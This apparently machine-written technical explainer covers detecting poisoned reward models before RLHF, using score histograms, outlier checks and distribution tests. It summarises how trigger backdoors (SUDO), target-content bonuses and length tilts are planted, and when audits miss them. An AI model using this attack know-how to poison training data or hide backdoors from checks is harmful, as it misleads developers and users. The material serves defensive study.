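# Checking a reward model for poisoning before reinforcement learning: score distributions, outlier rewards, category results and comparison with a trusted model

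## What a reward model's scores are and how poisoning changes them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers build reward models because nobody can write down a rule for "helpful" or "tactful", but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect a large number of these choices, train a reward model on them, and then use its scores in place of human judgments. A language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy until it writes more of what scores well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

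Poisoning is deliberate tampering with preference data so that the reward model learns a preference the attacker chose. The data comes from hired annotators, users of chat services and public datasets, and nobody reads all of it. Controlling a few per cent of the data can be enough to poison the model. Poisoning changes the model's scores, so an auditor can look for it in the finished reward model before reinforcement learning starts.

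### From picks to scores

One item of training data is a preference pair: a prompt, the response that a person chose, and the response that the person rejected. The reward model itself is usually an ordinary language model in which developers have swapped the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number. To fit it they borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person would choose one response over the other:

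P(chosen over rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. The difference inside the brackets is the margin: the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected response to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model to make the Bradley-Terry loss small on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

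Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The margin is 1.5, so the model gives the labelled preference a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If an attacker swaps the labels on that pair, the margin becomes −1.5, the probability falls to about 0.18 and the loss rises to about 1.70. A pair's effect on the margin during training is proportional to the slope of the loss, whose size is one minus the probability. That is 0.18 for the honest pair and 0.82 for the swapped pair, so the swapped pair pushes the margin the other way four and a half times as hard. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly hardly change it, which is part of the reason a small number of poisoned pairs has a large effect.

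Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the margin nor the loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), notes that this training objective constrains only relative differences, so a single score means little on its own. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is an openly published recipe for training a language model after pretraining. Its reward model gave the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs, an average score of −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. Both averages are negative, but the average margin is a healthy 4.18.

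Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs with a margin above zero. Annotators disagree about many pairs, so nobody expects accuracy near 100%. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered 73% very strong on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

### Why look before reinforcement learning starts

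In its standard form, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, starting model)

where y is a response that the policy wrote to prompt x. The second term is a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the model that the policy started as. Without it the policy tends to collapse into nonsense. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, though, and has no bearing on whether the reward deserves pursuing. A poisoned bonus that the policy can collect by adding a few words probably costs it little.

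Many current recipes, including *Rufus-Air*, sample a group of responses to the same prompt and push each one up or down according to how its score compares with the group's average. Suppose one of sixteen equally good responses contains something that a poisoned reward model over-rewards by 0.1. Some versions of the method divide by the group's standard deviation, and *Rufus-Air* calculates that a single winner among sixteen then gets the same push, 3.75, whether it wins by 1.0 or by 0.1. That calculation was about noisy grading by a language model, but the arithmetic also holds for a poisoned bonus. The effect is weaker in practice because the other fifteen scores differ, but an auditor still cannot dismiss a bonus because it looks small.

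Reinforcement learning is also the expensive step. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a cost of $2.6 million for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. Xiaomi's rewards draw on test suites and grading agents, so these figures are only a guide to what a run costs. Training a reward model usually takes less compute, from a few GPU-hours to several thousand in the figures Liu and colleagues gathered. Scoring text with a trained reward model is fast. In one comparison in their survey, a reward model that simply returns a number scored 1,000 samples in 18.7 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 responses take about three minutes.

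Once a policy has learned a defect, the defect is in its weights and in the text it has written since, some of which may be used to train the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, and GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward signal, but for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool it had to rely on a written instruction to limit mentions of the creatures. A reward bonus planted by an attacker would spread in the same way.

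### Three forms of poisoning

Attackers' methods vary a good deal, but their effects on the scores take three main forms.

The first is a trigger: a word, phrase or property of the prompt that switches the implanted preference on. Without the trigger, the reward model ranks the two responses as people would. With it, the order reverses:

r(x, rejected) < r(x, chosen)

r(x + trigger, rejected) > r(x + trigger, chosen)

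Rando and Tramèr built such reward models by adding the word SUDO to some prompts and swapping the labels, and they released the models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses their 7-billion-parameter model, trained with 10% of the pairs poisoned, as a test case.

Poisoning can also work through the response, with no trigger in the prompt. Target content is content in a response that a poisoned reward model has learned to over-reward. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a policy mention one of six names, among them Coca Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood, in a positive or negative light. They had a language model rewrite good replies to mention the name in the desired tone, then added three kinds of pair to the data. In 1,000 pairs, the rewritten reply was marked as better than a reply that people had rejected. In 500, it was marked as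 better than a reply that mentioned the same name in the opposite tone, and in another 500, the rejected reply was marked as better than the opposite-tone reply. The reward model learned to rank rewritten replies above the good replies they came from, even though no pair compared the two directly.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then used the reward model to train a policy in three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote 32 replies per prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the team trained the policy on the selected replies. With a positive tone and HH-RLHF data, each of the six names ended up in at least 95% of the answers to test prompts. Negative mentions were harder to implant, and five of the 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset stayed at 3% or below. The team had also put rewritten replies into the data for the policy's earlier fine-tuning, which helped. Based on which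 attacks succeeded, they estimated that an attacker who poisons only the reward model would probably need a policy that already mentions the name in more than about 5% of its samples, because reinforcement learning can only amplify what the policy sometimes writes.

The third form is a broad tilt, which slightly changes how the model scores a property that every response has, such as length. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can only swap labels and who wants longer answers, since many services charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). The method first keeps the pairs in which people chose the shorter response, then narrows these to the pairs with the smallest score gaps under a clean reward model. Swapping a label changes the loss by exactly the size of the gap, so swapping labels on these pairs does the least harm to the model's other judgements.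 Of these, the method swaps the labels on the pairs that differ most in length, up to 5% of the training data. After reinforcement learning, the policy's answers averaged 86 tokens instead of 63. Swapping the same number of labels at random among the pairs with a shorter chosen response raised the average only to 74 tokens and did more damage to safety.

The table compares the effects of poisoning on the reward models. All figures are percentages, with the clean model's first and the poisoned model's second.

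| Form | Experiment | Share of pairs poisoned | Ordinary test accuracy | Measure of the implanted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the prompt | Rando and Tramèr | 10 | 73.1 → 74.1 | Accuracy with the trigger present: 73.3 → 27.2 |
| Target content in the response | Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF data | 4.6 | 71.8 → 71.8 | Rewritten reply scores above the good original: 22.2 → 87.8 |
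| Broad tilt towards length | Wang and colleagues | 5 | 69.9 → 69.0 | Longer response scores above the shorter: 41.5 → 50.2 |

A reward model poisoned through a trigger or target content can still have normal accuracy on an ordinary test, because the held-out pairs hardly ever contain either one and the implanted preference rarely affects the result. On the other pairs, the poisoned model has learned the same preferences as a clean one.

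The tilt towards length is much the weakest of the three effects, and the loss suggests why. A made-up trigger word occurs only in the attacker's pairs, so no honest pair counteracts it. Length differs in nearly every pair, so the attacker's 5% of pairs compete with the honest 95%. The tilt is also hard to spot without a clean model for comparison. The clean model in this experiment favoured the longer response 41.5% of the time, and poisoning raised that to 50.2%, which on its own would look like no preference about length.

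An attack can also combine these forms. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues swapped labels only on prompts that contained "How". The resulting policy wrote a longer answer than the clean policy on 70% of test questions that began with "How", compared with 54% of other prompts. Because "How" is an everyday word, a search for strange strings in the prompts would miss this trigger.

### Checking the scores of a finished reward model

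Filtering the preference pairs before training looks unpromising as a defence against the attacks above, though a filter that worked could identify the bad pairs and perhaps the person who supplied them. Rando and Tramèr observe that data meant to teach harmlessness is supposed to contain harmful prompts and responses, so finding some is no evidence of an attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues judged detection in the data ineffective because their rewritten replies were so similar to the originals in wording and meaning.

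To check the scores, an auditor runs text through the finished reward model and examines the scores it gives. This doesn't require access to the training data, which matters because teams often use an off-the-shelf reward model, as in *Rufus-Air*. However, these checks cannot identify which training pairs were poisoned.

Statistical checks also suit scalar reward models, which return only a number, better than generative ones, which write out a judgement from which the developer extracts a grade. Liu and colleagues, who draw this distinction between the two kinds, found that generative models are slower (92.5 seconds per 1,000 samples in the comparison mentioned earlier, against 18.7) but often generalise better to unfamiliar material. Their written reasons also give an auditor something to read. Their grades are less useful for statistics, because a grade out of ten produces many ties, and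 *Rufus-Air* reports that a language model grading the same answer repeatedly did not always give it the same grade. Scalar models return finely graded numbers without reasons, so an auditor has only the numbers to work with. In the *Rufus-Air* recipe, programs check answers in mathematics and code, a language model grades web research, and a scalar reward model scores open-ended quality, which no program can check. The scalar model's stage comes last because policies so readily learn to game a learned reward.

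The auditor needs an audit set, which is the collection of prompts and responses to score, and can then put four questions to the results:

1. Overall histogram: do the scores, taken all together, have the centre, spread and tails that a clean reward model would give?
2. Unusually high rewards for narrow content: do responses that share a name, a phrase or a theme score higher than their quality can explain?
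3. Results by category: does accuracy or the typical margin break down in one slice of the audit set, such as safety prompts or long responses, while the average holds up?
4. Comparison with a reference model, meaning a reward model that the auditor believes to be clean: once both models' scores are on the same scale, do the differences between them, the residuals, gather around anything in particular?

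The fourth question could expose the tilt towards length in the table, and the second is the most direct check for target content. A trigger is harder to detect, because a trigger that appears in none of the audit set's prompts does not change the answer to any of the four questions.

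## Choosing what to score and putting scores on one scale

Target content has the same limitation as a trigger: if it is missing from the audit set, no check can find it. Suppose a poisoned reward model adds a bonus b to every response that praises a certain company, and otherwise scores exactly as a clean model would:

r_poisoned(x, y) = r_clean(x, y) + b, if y praises the company

r_poisoned(x, y) = r_clean(x, y), if it does not

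If no response in the audit set praises the company, the two models give identical scores, so every histogram or average of those scores is identical too. In practice, poisoning may also shift other scores, but retraining a clean model with a new random seed shifts them too.

### Where the text comes from

Benchmarks are the most convenient source of prompts and responses to score. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. They matched most of the prompts with one good response and three bad ones. The labels are fairly reliable because the team checked responses with programs, with other language models and by hand.

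A benchmark doesn't include responses written by the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that the policy did much worse when it and the reward model came from different base models, even if the reward model did well on the benchmark. A reward model's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that one reward model had about a 66% chance of scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one when Llama-3-8B wrote them, and 56% when Claude 3 Haiku did. If the benchmark is public, the attacker can also download it and confirm that the poisoning doesn't show.

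Held-out preference data, the pairs a developer set aside from the training collection, covers the right topics but comes from the same suppliers as the training data. If an attacker poisoned 5% of the collection before the split, about 50 of every 1,000 held-out pairs are the attacker's, and agreeing with their labels raises the poisoned model's measured accuracy. The scores on those pairs are still useful because the pairs contain the content the attacker targeted, but the labels are unreliable for checking the model.

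Fresh responses from the policy most closely match what the reward model will score during training, but they are also where clean reward models disagree most. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. Within a set, accuracy on held-out preference pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 fresh responses, their choices differed more than half the time. An auditor therefore can't assume that disagreement on fresh responses is caused by poisoning.

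Fresh responses leave out content that the policy rarely writes yet. Content as common as the 5% threshold that Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated for their attack is easy to sample. But that estimate came from only three rounds of selection, and a long reinforcement learning run, which draws far more samples, could probably amplify rarer content.

An auditor can partly fill this gap by having a language model rewrite ordinary good responses so that they praise a company or recommend a product, then scoring both versions with the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues made their attack data in much the same way, so these rewrites should expose that kind of poisoning if the auditor guesses what content the attacker used.

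### How many responses per prompt

The chance of finding rare content depends mostly on the total number of responses. Spreading them over many prompts also helps, because a policy that hasn't mentioned airlines in fifteen responses to an algebra question is unlikely to do so in the sixteenth. With 1,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, content that occurs in one response in 1,000 appears about 16 times. Content that occurs in one in 10,000 has roughly a 20% chance of not appearing, and more if it clusters in a few prompts. Scoring all 16,000 responses takes about five minutes at the speed given earlier, though generating them takes longer.

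The auditor also needs several responses to each prompt to estimate the prompt's average score. The error in that average is about half the standard deviation of the scores with four responses, a quarter with 16 and an eighth with 64. Sixteen is a reasonable default, and Malik and colleagues used that number when they tested how well reward models pick the best response. But 16 responses are too few to show the shape of a prompt's score distribution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 8,192 responses per test prompt and found that the scores need not follow a bell curve.

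The top-scoring response in each group is worth reading because it is a rough preview of what reinforcement learning will favour, though only for small movements away from the starting model. Picking the best of n responses moves the output away from that model by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Eisenstein and colleagues cite. The bound is 1.8 for 16 responses, 3.2 for 64 and 8.0 for 8,192, so moving further takes many more samples.

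### Tampered benchmarks

An attacker can also tamper with the benchmark. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied poisoned data that raises a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to train on it. They fine-tuned two small language models on three tasks, in five setups that varied which data the attacker controlled and how the developer used it. In all 30 combinations, the benchmark score rose and the hidden behaviour appeared on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger.

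In the simplest arrangement, the attacker poisoned the training data and left the benchmark alone. Scores on the clean benchmark rose by 2 to 37 points while the trigger worked at least 91% of the time, so the benchmark scores didn't reveal the attack. In another arrangement, the attacker controlled both the training set and the test set. For two of the tasks, the wording of the instructions in both sets revealed the right answer, which pushed scores above 99%. The test set contained no trigger examples for a reader to find.

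Filtering out improbable wording also did poorly. Wu and colleagues set such a filter to flag at most 5% of clean examples, and it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text, so a filter for unusually predictable text might do better.

Wu and colleagues tested language models that write answers and did not train a reward model. Their closest test used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trigger worked at most 30% of the time in that test, but the two models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred response in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs. A reward model only has to rank responses, so these two percentages are probably a better guide to its vulnerability than the trigger's success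 rate, although they come from pairs that the models had trained on.

An auditor should therefore not take the benchmark from whoever supplied the preference data, and should write some prompts privately. Paraphrasing a suspect benchmark is not a substitute, because rewording could delete the string that activates the implanted preference. When Wu and colleagues had language models reword poisoned examples, triggers made of rare tokens disappeared completely, while a trigger consisting of AI as a topic survived in more than 99% of cases. Any paraphrases should be used alongside the original prompts.

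### Chat-template errors

A chat template is the set of markers that shows a model where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. A reward model trained with one template can give misleading scores if the auditor's software uses a different one or leaves out a marker.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how changes to the input affect reward model scores. They attached responses to unrelated prompts, which normally lowers the score sharply. When they removed the end-of-text marker, the drop shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use such a marker. Removing the start marker hardly changed the results. Leaving out the earlier turns of a conversation moved the final response's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all 17 models tested.

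If only one of the two models has such an error, the difference between their scores can look like tampering. The simplest safeguard is to reproduce a published benchmark result first. In twelve such comparisons, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came within 1.0 point of the published figure each time. The auditor should also check the length limit, because software that cuts long inputs on the right removes the end of the response, including any target content there. Some models return several scores, such as a helpfulness score and a combined score, and the audit should use the one that the training run will use.

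### Why raw histograms of two models are not comparable

Preference pairs leave the level of the scores open: the earlier example of adding 100 to both scores also works with a different number for each prompt. Take any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and add it to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The constant cancels out of every margin:

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected) = r(x, chosen) + c(x) − r(x, rejected) − c(x) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

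The Bradley-Terry loss therefore stays the same.

Adding c(x) makes no difference to the ideal result of reinforcement learning either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

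Two equally good reward models can therefore have very different histograms. On one set of rated responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. Few of the models that *RewardBench* (2024) tested had bell-shaped scores, and even fewer had scores centred on zero. Some developers do constrain the level of the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, and models that learn from numerical ratings take their level from the ratings. The auditor can't assume that both models in a comparison had their levels set in the same way.

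Raw scores can be misleading because two reward models can have very different score distributions and still rank every pair of responses the same way, with identical accuracy. For example, say model A's scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and model B doubles each of A's scores and subtracts 5.8. B's mean is then 2 × 1.2 − 5.8 = −3.4, and its standard deviation is 4.0. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 73% of A's scores are above zero, compared with only 20% of B's.

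The shift of −5.8 has no effect on training, but the doubling does unless the developer adjusts for it. A margin of 1.5 in A becomes 3.0 in B, which raises the Bradley-Terry probability from 0.82 to 0.95. In reinforcement learning, B with β = 0.2 leads to the same ideal policy as A with β = 0.1, so a developer who replaces A with B without changing β in effect halves the penalty for drifting.

### Removing the offset and the scale

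An auditor can remove these arbitrary differences in several ways, but each can also remove evidence of poisoning. Suppose a clean model scores four responses to one prompt as 0, 1, 2 and 3. A poisoned model adds 6 to the last response's score because that response contains target content, so the scores become 0, 1, 2 and 9. The table shows how each method changes the last response's score.

| Treatment | Clean model | Poisoned model |
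|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3 | 9 |
| Margin over the third response | 1 | 7 |
| Score minus the prompt's average | 1.5 | 6 |
| The same, divided by the prompt's standard deviation | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Rank among the four | 1st | 1st |

Margins include the whole bonus here, but it cancels out when both responses contain the target content. Margins also don't correct for scale. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) converts each margin into a Bradley-Terry probability, then compares the same pairs before and after a change to the text. The probabilities run from 0 to 1 for every model, but the same bonus changes them less near either end. A bonus of 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 when the original margin is 0, but only from 0.993 to 0.999 when it is 5.

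Centring subtracts the prompt's average score, which removes c(x) and keeps most of the bonus as long as few of the responses contain the target content. If all four contain it, as can easily happen when the prompt asks about the company by name, the poisoned scores are 6, 7, 8 and 9, and every row of the table except the first is the same for both models. A uniform uplift across every possible response would be harmless in reinforcement learning, because it is another c(x), but one that is uniform only in the sample is dangerous, because the policy could still earn the bonus elsewhere by mentioning the company.

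Centring on separate responses, written by another model without the target content, makes the uplift visible again. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred scores on twelve such responses per prompt, but theirs were two to three times as long as the ones under test, and a reward model that favours length would skew the baseline. When they kept the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts, centring lowered the average human rating of the selection by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for all six reward models, so the level of the scores carries some information about quality. The level also matters for security if the developer uses the reward model to filter training data across prompts, since a uniform uplift on one topic would let more of that topic through.

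Standardising scores over the whole audit set (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation) makes models A and B identical, but it leaves c(x) in place and hides any poisoning that shifts or stretches the whole distribution. A large bonus also increases the standard deviation, which makes the bonus look smaller. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 1 and 2% of responses gain a bonus of 6, the standard deviation rises to 1.31 and the bonus becomes 4.6 after standardising. The median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) are safer because they barely change. Rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, as *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) does, is riskier. If ordinary scores run from −10 to 10 and one response gets 50, the ordinary scores all fall in the bottom third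 of the new scale.

*DARC* (2026) standardises scores within each prompt, which removes the offset and the scale. This greatly shrinks large bonuses, as the table shows. However big the bonus, one response's standardised score cannot exceed 1.5 in a group of four, or 3.75 in a group of 16, as *Rufus-Air* calculated for the larger group. Standardising also magnifies trivial differences when the responses score about the same, and it fails if they tie exactly, which is why *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the divisor. It is still useful when the training run standardises in the same way, because it gives the rewards that the policy will actually receive.

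Ranks within a prompt stay the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order, but a bonus affects them only when it moves one response past another. If the weakest response in the example had received the bonus, it would have moved from last to first. Ranks therefore work best when the target content is planted in mediocre responses.

Centring the scores is the best starting point for most of the checks. Because centring removes any uniform increase, the raw scores are kept too. Comparing two models also requires putting their scores on a common scale. EPIC distance, a published measure of how far two reward functions differ, does this as part of its calculation.

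### Coarse grades from judge models

None of these treatments can add detail that the scores lack. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had three open language models grade responses from 1 to 5, and the most likely grade was 5 for 55%, 69% and 77% of the responses. A bonus for target content cannot raise a grade that is already 5. Scalar models can have a milder form of this problem. Among six video reward models in *RewardVerse* (2026), two gave most of their scores near the bottom of the range and two gave many near the top.

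Tied scores are the other difficulty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 grade each response ten times and averaged the grades. Even then, 27% and 36% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, respectively. If the judge's software gives the probability of each grade, the auditor can average the grades weighted by those probabilities. This breaks most ties without repeated sampling, but scores still cluster near the top of the scale. With this method, the three open judges' median scores were between 4.62 and 4.89.

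## Checking whether the overall score distribution has shifted

The simplest check compares the suspect reward model's overall score distribution with that of a reference model. An auditor scores the audit set with both models, puts the scores on the same scale and compares the shapes of the two distributions. This doesn't require preference labels or a guess about what the attacker wanted.

A histogram of scores shows how many responses got each score but not which ones, so some attacks leave it unchanged. If a trigger swapped the scores of the two responses in every pair, every ranking would reverse but the histogram would stay the same. A histogram of margins (the preferred response's score minus the other's) would reveal the attack because every margin would change sign. It requires pairs with trustworthy labels, and an auditor who has them should draw both histograms.

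### Comparing by eye and by quantiles

Suppose the clean scores for an audit set of 16,000 responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. 80 of the responses (0.5%) contain target content, and the poisoned model adds 6 to their scores. In a histogram with bars a quarter of a standard deviation wide, the tallest bar holds about 1,600 responses, while the affected responses form a bump near 6 whose tallest bar holds about eight. The bump is too small to see on an ordinary vertical axis but stands out on a logarithmic one, because a clean model would give almost no responses a score near 6. If the bonus were 1 instead of 6, the affected responses would fall in bars that already hold hundreds, and neither axis would reveal them.

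The bonus of 6 mainly changes the highest quantiles. It raises the median from 0 to 0.006, the 95th percentile from 1.64 to 1.69, the 99th from 2.33 to 2.57 and the 99.9th from 3.09 to 6.84. A summary that reports only the median and interquartile range would therefore miss the bonus. But the 99.9th percentile of 16,000 scores is noisy because it depends on only about 16 responses. Tests designed for the upper tail handle this noise better.

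A quantile-quantile plot compares the two models' score quantiles, with one point per percentile. If one model's scores are a shifted and stretched copy of the other's, the points lie on a straight line. The auditor can therefore use this plot on raw scores, before choosing any of the scaling methods described earlier. An excess of high scores in one model bends the line at the top end.

### What each test statistic notices

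Three families of statistics reduce the comparison to a single number. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) describes how they are related.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic uses the cumulative curve F(s), the share of scores at or below s. It is the largest vertical gap between the two models' curves:

D = max over s of |F_A(s) − F_B(s)|

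If two large independent samples of n scores each come from the same distribution, D exceeds 1.358·√(2/n) about 5% of the time. This threshold is 0.015 at n = 16,000, and it doesn't depend on the distribution's shape as long as ties are rare.

The Wasserstein distance measures horizontal gaps. With equally long lists, the auditor sorts both, pairs the lowest score with the lowest and so on upwards, and averages the absolute differences. In terms of the quantile functions Q, which give the score at each percentile t:

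W = ∫ |Q_A(t) − Q_B(t)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The energy distance compares typical distances between the two lists with typical distances within each:

E = 2·mean|a − b| − mean|a − a′| − mean|b − b′|

Here a and a′ are random scores from model A, and b and b′ are random scores from model B. For single numbers, this equals twice the squared vertical gap between the cumulative curves, summed over the whole scale. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) makes the same comparison using a similarity measure, called a kernel, instead of distance. Ramdas and colleagues note that every kernel has a matching distance, so the two tests belong to one family. The common Gaussian kernel treats any two scores more than a few kernel widths apart as equally dissimilar.

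The table shows how three changes to the bell-shaped clean scores would register, leaving out sampling noise.

| Change | KS | Wasserstein | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of scores rise by 6 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5% of scores rise by 60 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.0029 |
| Every score rises by 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

The KS statistic is the same for a bonus of 6 and a bonus of 60 because it depends only on how many scores move past a given point. It responds more strongly to a tiny rise in every score, which is the least interesting of the three changes to an auditor. The Wasserstein distance grows with the size of the bonus, so it is better for detecting large bonuses on rare content. In the first row, the average score rises by 0.03, which is about two and a half standard errors with 16,000 responses per model, while the KS value is a third of its threshold. MMD with a Gaussian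 kernel behaves more like KS here, because under that kernel a score of 60 is no more different from the bulk than a score of 6.

The Wasserstein, energy and MMD statistics have no universal threshold, so auditors usually run a permutation test. They shuffle the labels "model A" and "model B" many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the original value.

Audit data also violate the KS test's assumption of independent samples in two ways. Responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, so sixteen of them carry less information than sixteen unrelated responses, and the standard KS threshold can produce too many false alarms. However, both models score the same text, so their scores are correlated, which makes the threshold too strict and can cause the test to miss real shifts. A permutation test that swaps the two models' scores for whole prompts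 at a time accounts for both problems.

### How small a shift can a histogram show?

Suppose poisoning affects a fraction ε of the audit set. Write F_0 for the clean cumulative curve and F_1 for the curve of the affected scores. If the affected responses would otherwise have had typical scores, the new curve is a mixture:

F_new = (1 − ε)F_0 + εF_1

Subtracting F_0 gives

F_new − F_0 = ε(F_1 − F_0)

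Both F_1 and F_0 lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed ε at any score. The same limit holds when the affected responses are atypical, because changing a fraction ε of the scores can't change any cumulative share by more than ε.

To find the sample size at which the largest possible gap reaches the 5% threshold, set ε = 1.358·√(2/n) and solve:

n = 2·(1.358/ε)²

The required sample size, n, is about 370 responses per sample if 10% of responses are affected, 37,000 if 1% are, 148,000 if 0.5% are (ε = 0.005), and 3.7 million if 0.1% are. Scoring 148,000 responses would take about 46 minutes at the speed quoted earlier, so obtaining that much suitable text is the greater obstacle.

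These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the affected scores no longer overlap with the others. If F_1 is the clean bell curve moved up by one standard deviation, the largest gap is only 0.38ε, and the required sample size rises from 148,000 to about a million. Even at the calculated size, the test would miss the shift in a good share of samples, because random variation sometimes pushes the measured gap below the true one.

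ε is the fraction of responses in the audit set that are affected, and it has no fixed relation to the share of training pairs that the attacker poisoned. If none of the auditor's prompts contain the trigger, ε is 0 and F_new equals F_0, so increasing the sample size doesn't help. The energy distance and the squared MMD can't detect the poisoning in that case either. For small ε, they shrink with its square, so when 0.5% of responses are affected, each is 1/40,000 of its value when all are affected.

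Comparing score distributions can also miss poisoning that affects every response. Suppose the poisoning adds 0.2 to a response's score for each standard deviation of extra length, and length is unrelated to the clean scores. The standard deviation of the scores then rises from 1 to 1.02. If length and the clean scores both follow bell curves, standardising removes that difference and the two histograms match, although nearly every score has changed.

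Image experiments show that detection gets harder as the affected share falls. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered 10%, 50% or 100% of a set of test images, for example by adding noise or rotating them, and tested whether the set still matched unaltered images. With 1,000 images, their best method based on one-dimensional tests detected 54% of the shifts when 10% of the images were altered, 72% at 50% and 84% at 100%. They suggested that outlier detection might suit the 10% case better, and they did not present their methods as a defence against a determined attacker.

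Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. With added noise, KS tests on individual pixels typically reached significance at 50 images when all were noisy, at 200 when half were, and only at 10,000 when a tenth were. For a tenth, the mixture bound gives a minimum of 370 images. The tests needed far more partly because noisy pixels often look like clean ones, and partly because each test must meet a stricter threshold when hundreds are run at once.

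Pullu and colleagues then altered a column of labels in a much larger table, 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. When they changed between 0.29% and 0.57% of the labels overall, and about 1.4% in the most affected stretches, neither of their two best tests could reliably tell altered stretches from unaltered ones. Each stretch had about 2.75 million rows, but the tests compared it with a reference of only 100,000 rows.

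### The SUDO trigger experiments

The poisoned reward models that Rando and Tramèr built in 2023 illustrate the case where ε is zero. They planted the SUDO trigger in randomly chosen harmlessness pairs and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters at several poisoning rates. They then tested each model on about 2,200 pairs, both unchanged and with SUDO added to every prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the harmless response scored higher.

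| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The lowest poisoning rate amounts to 212 pairs. The paper's text gives this rate as 0.05% in one place, but 10% is 4,253 pairs, so 212 pairs must be 0.5%.

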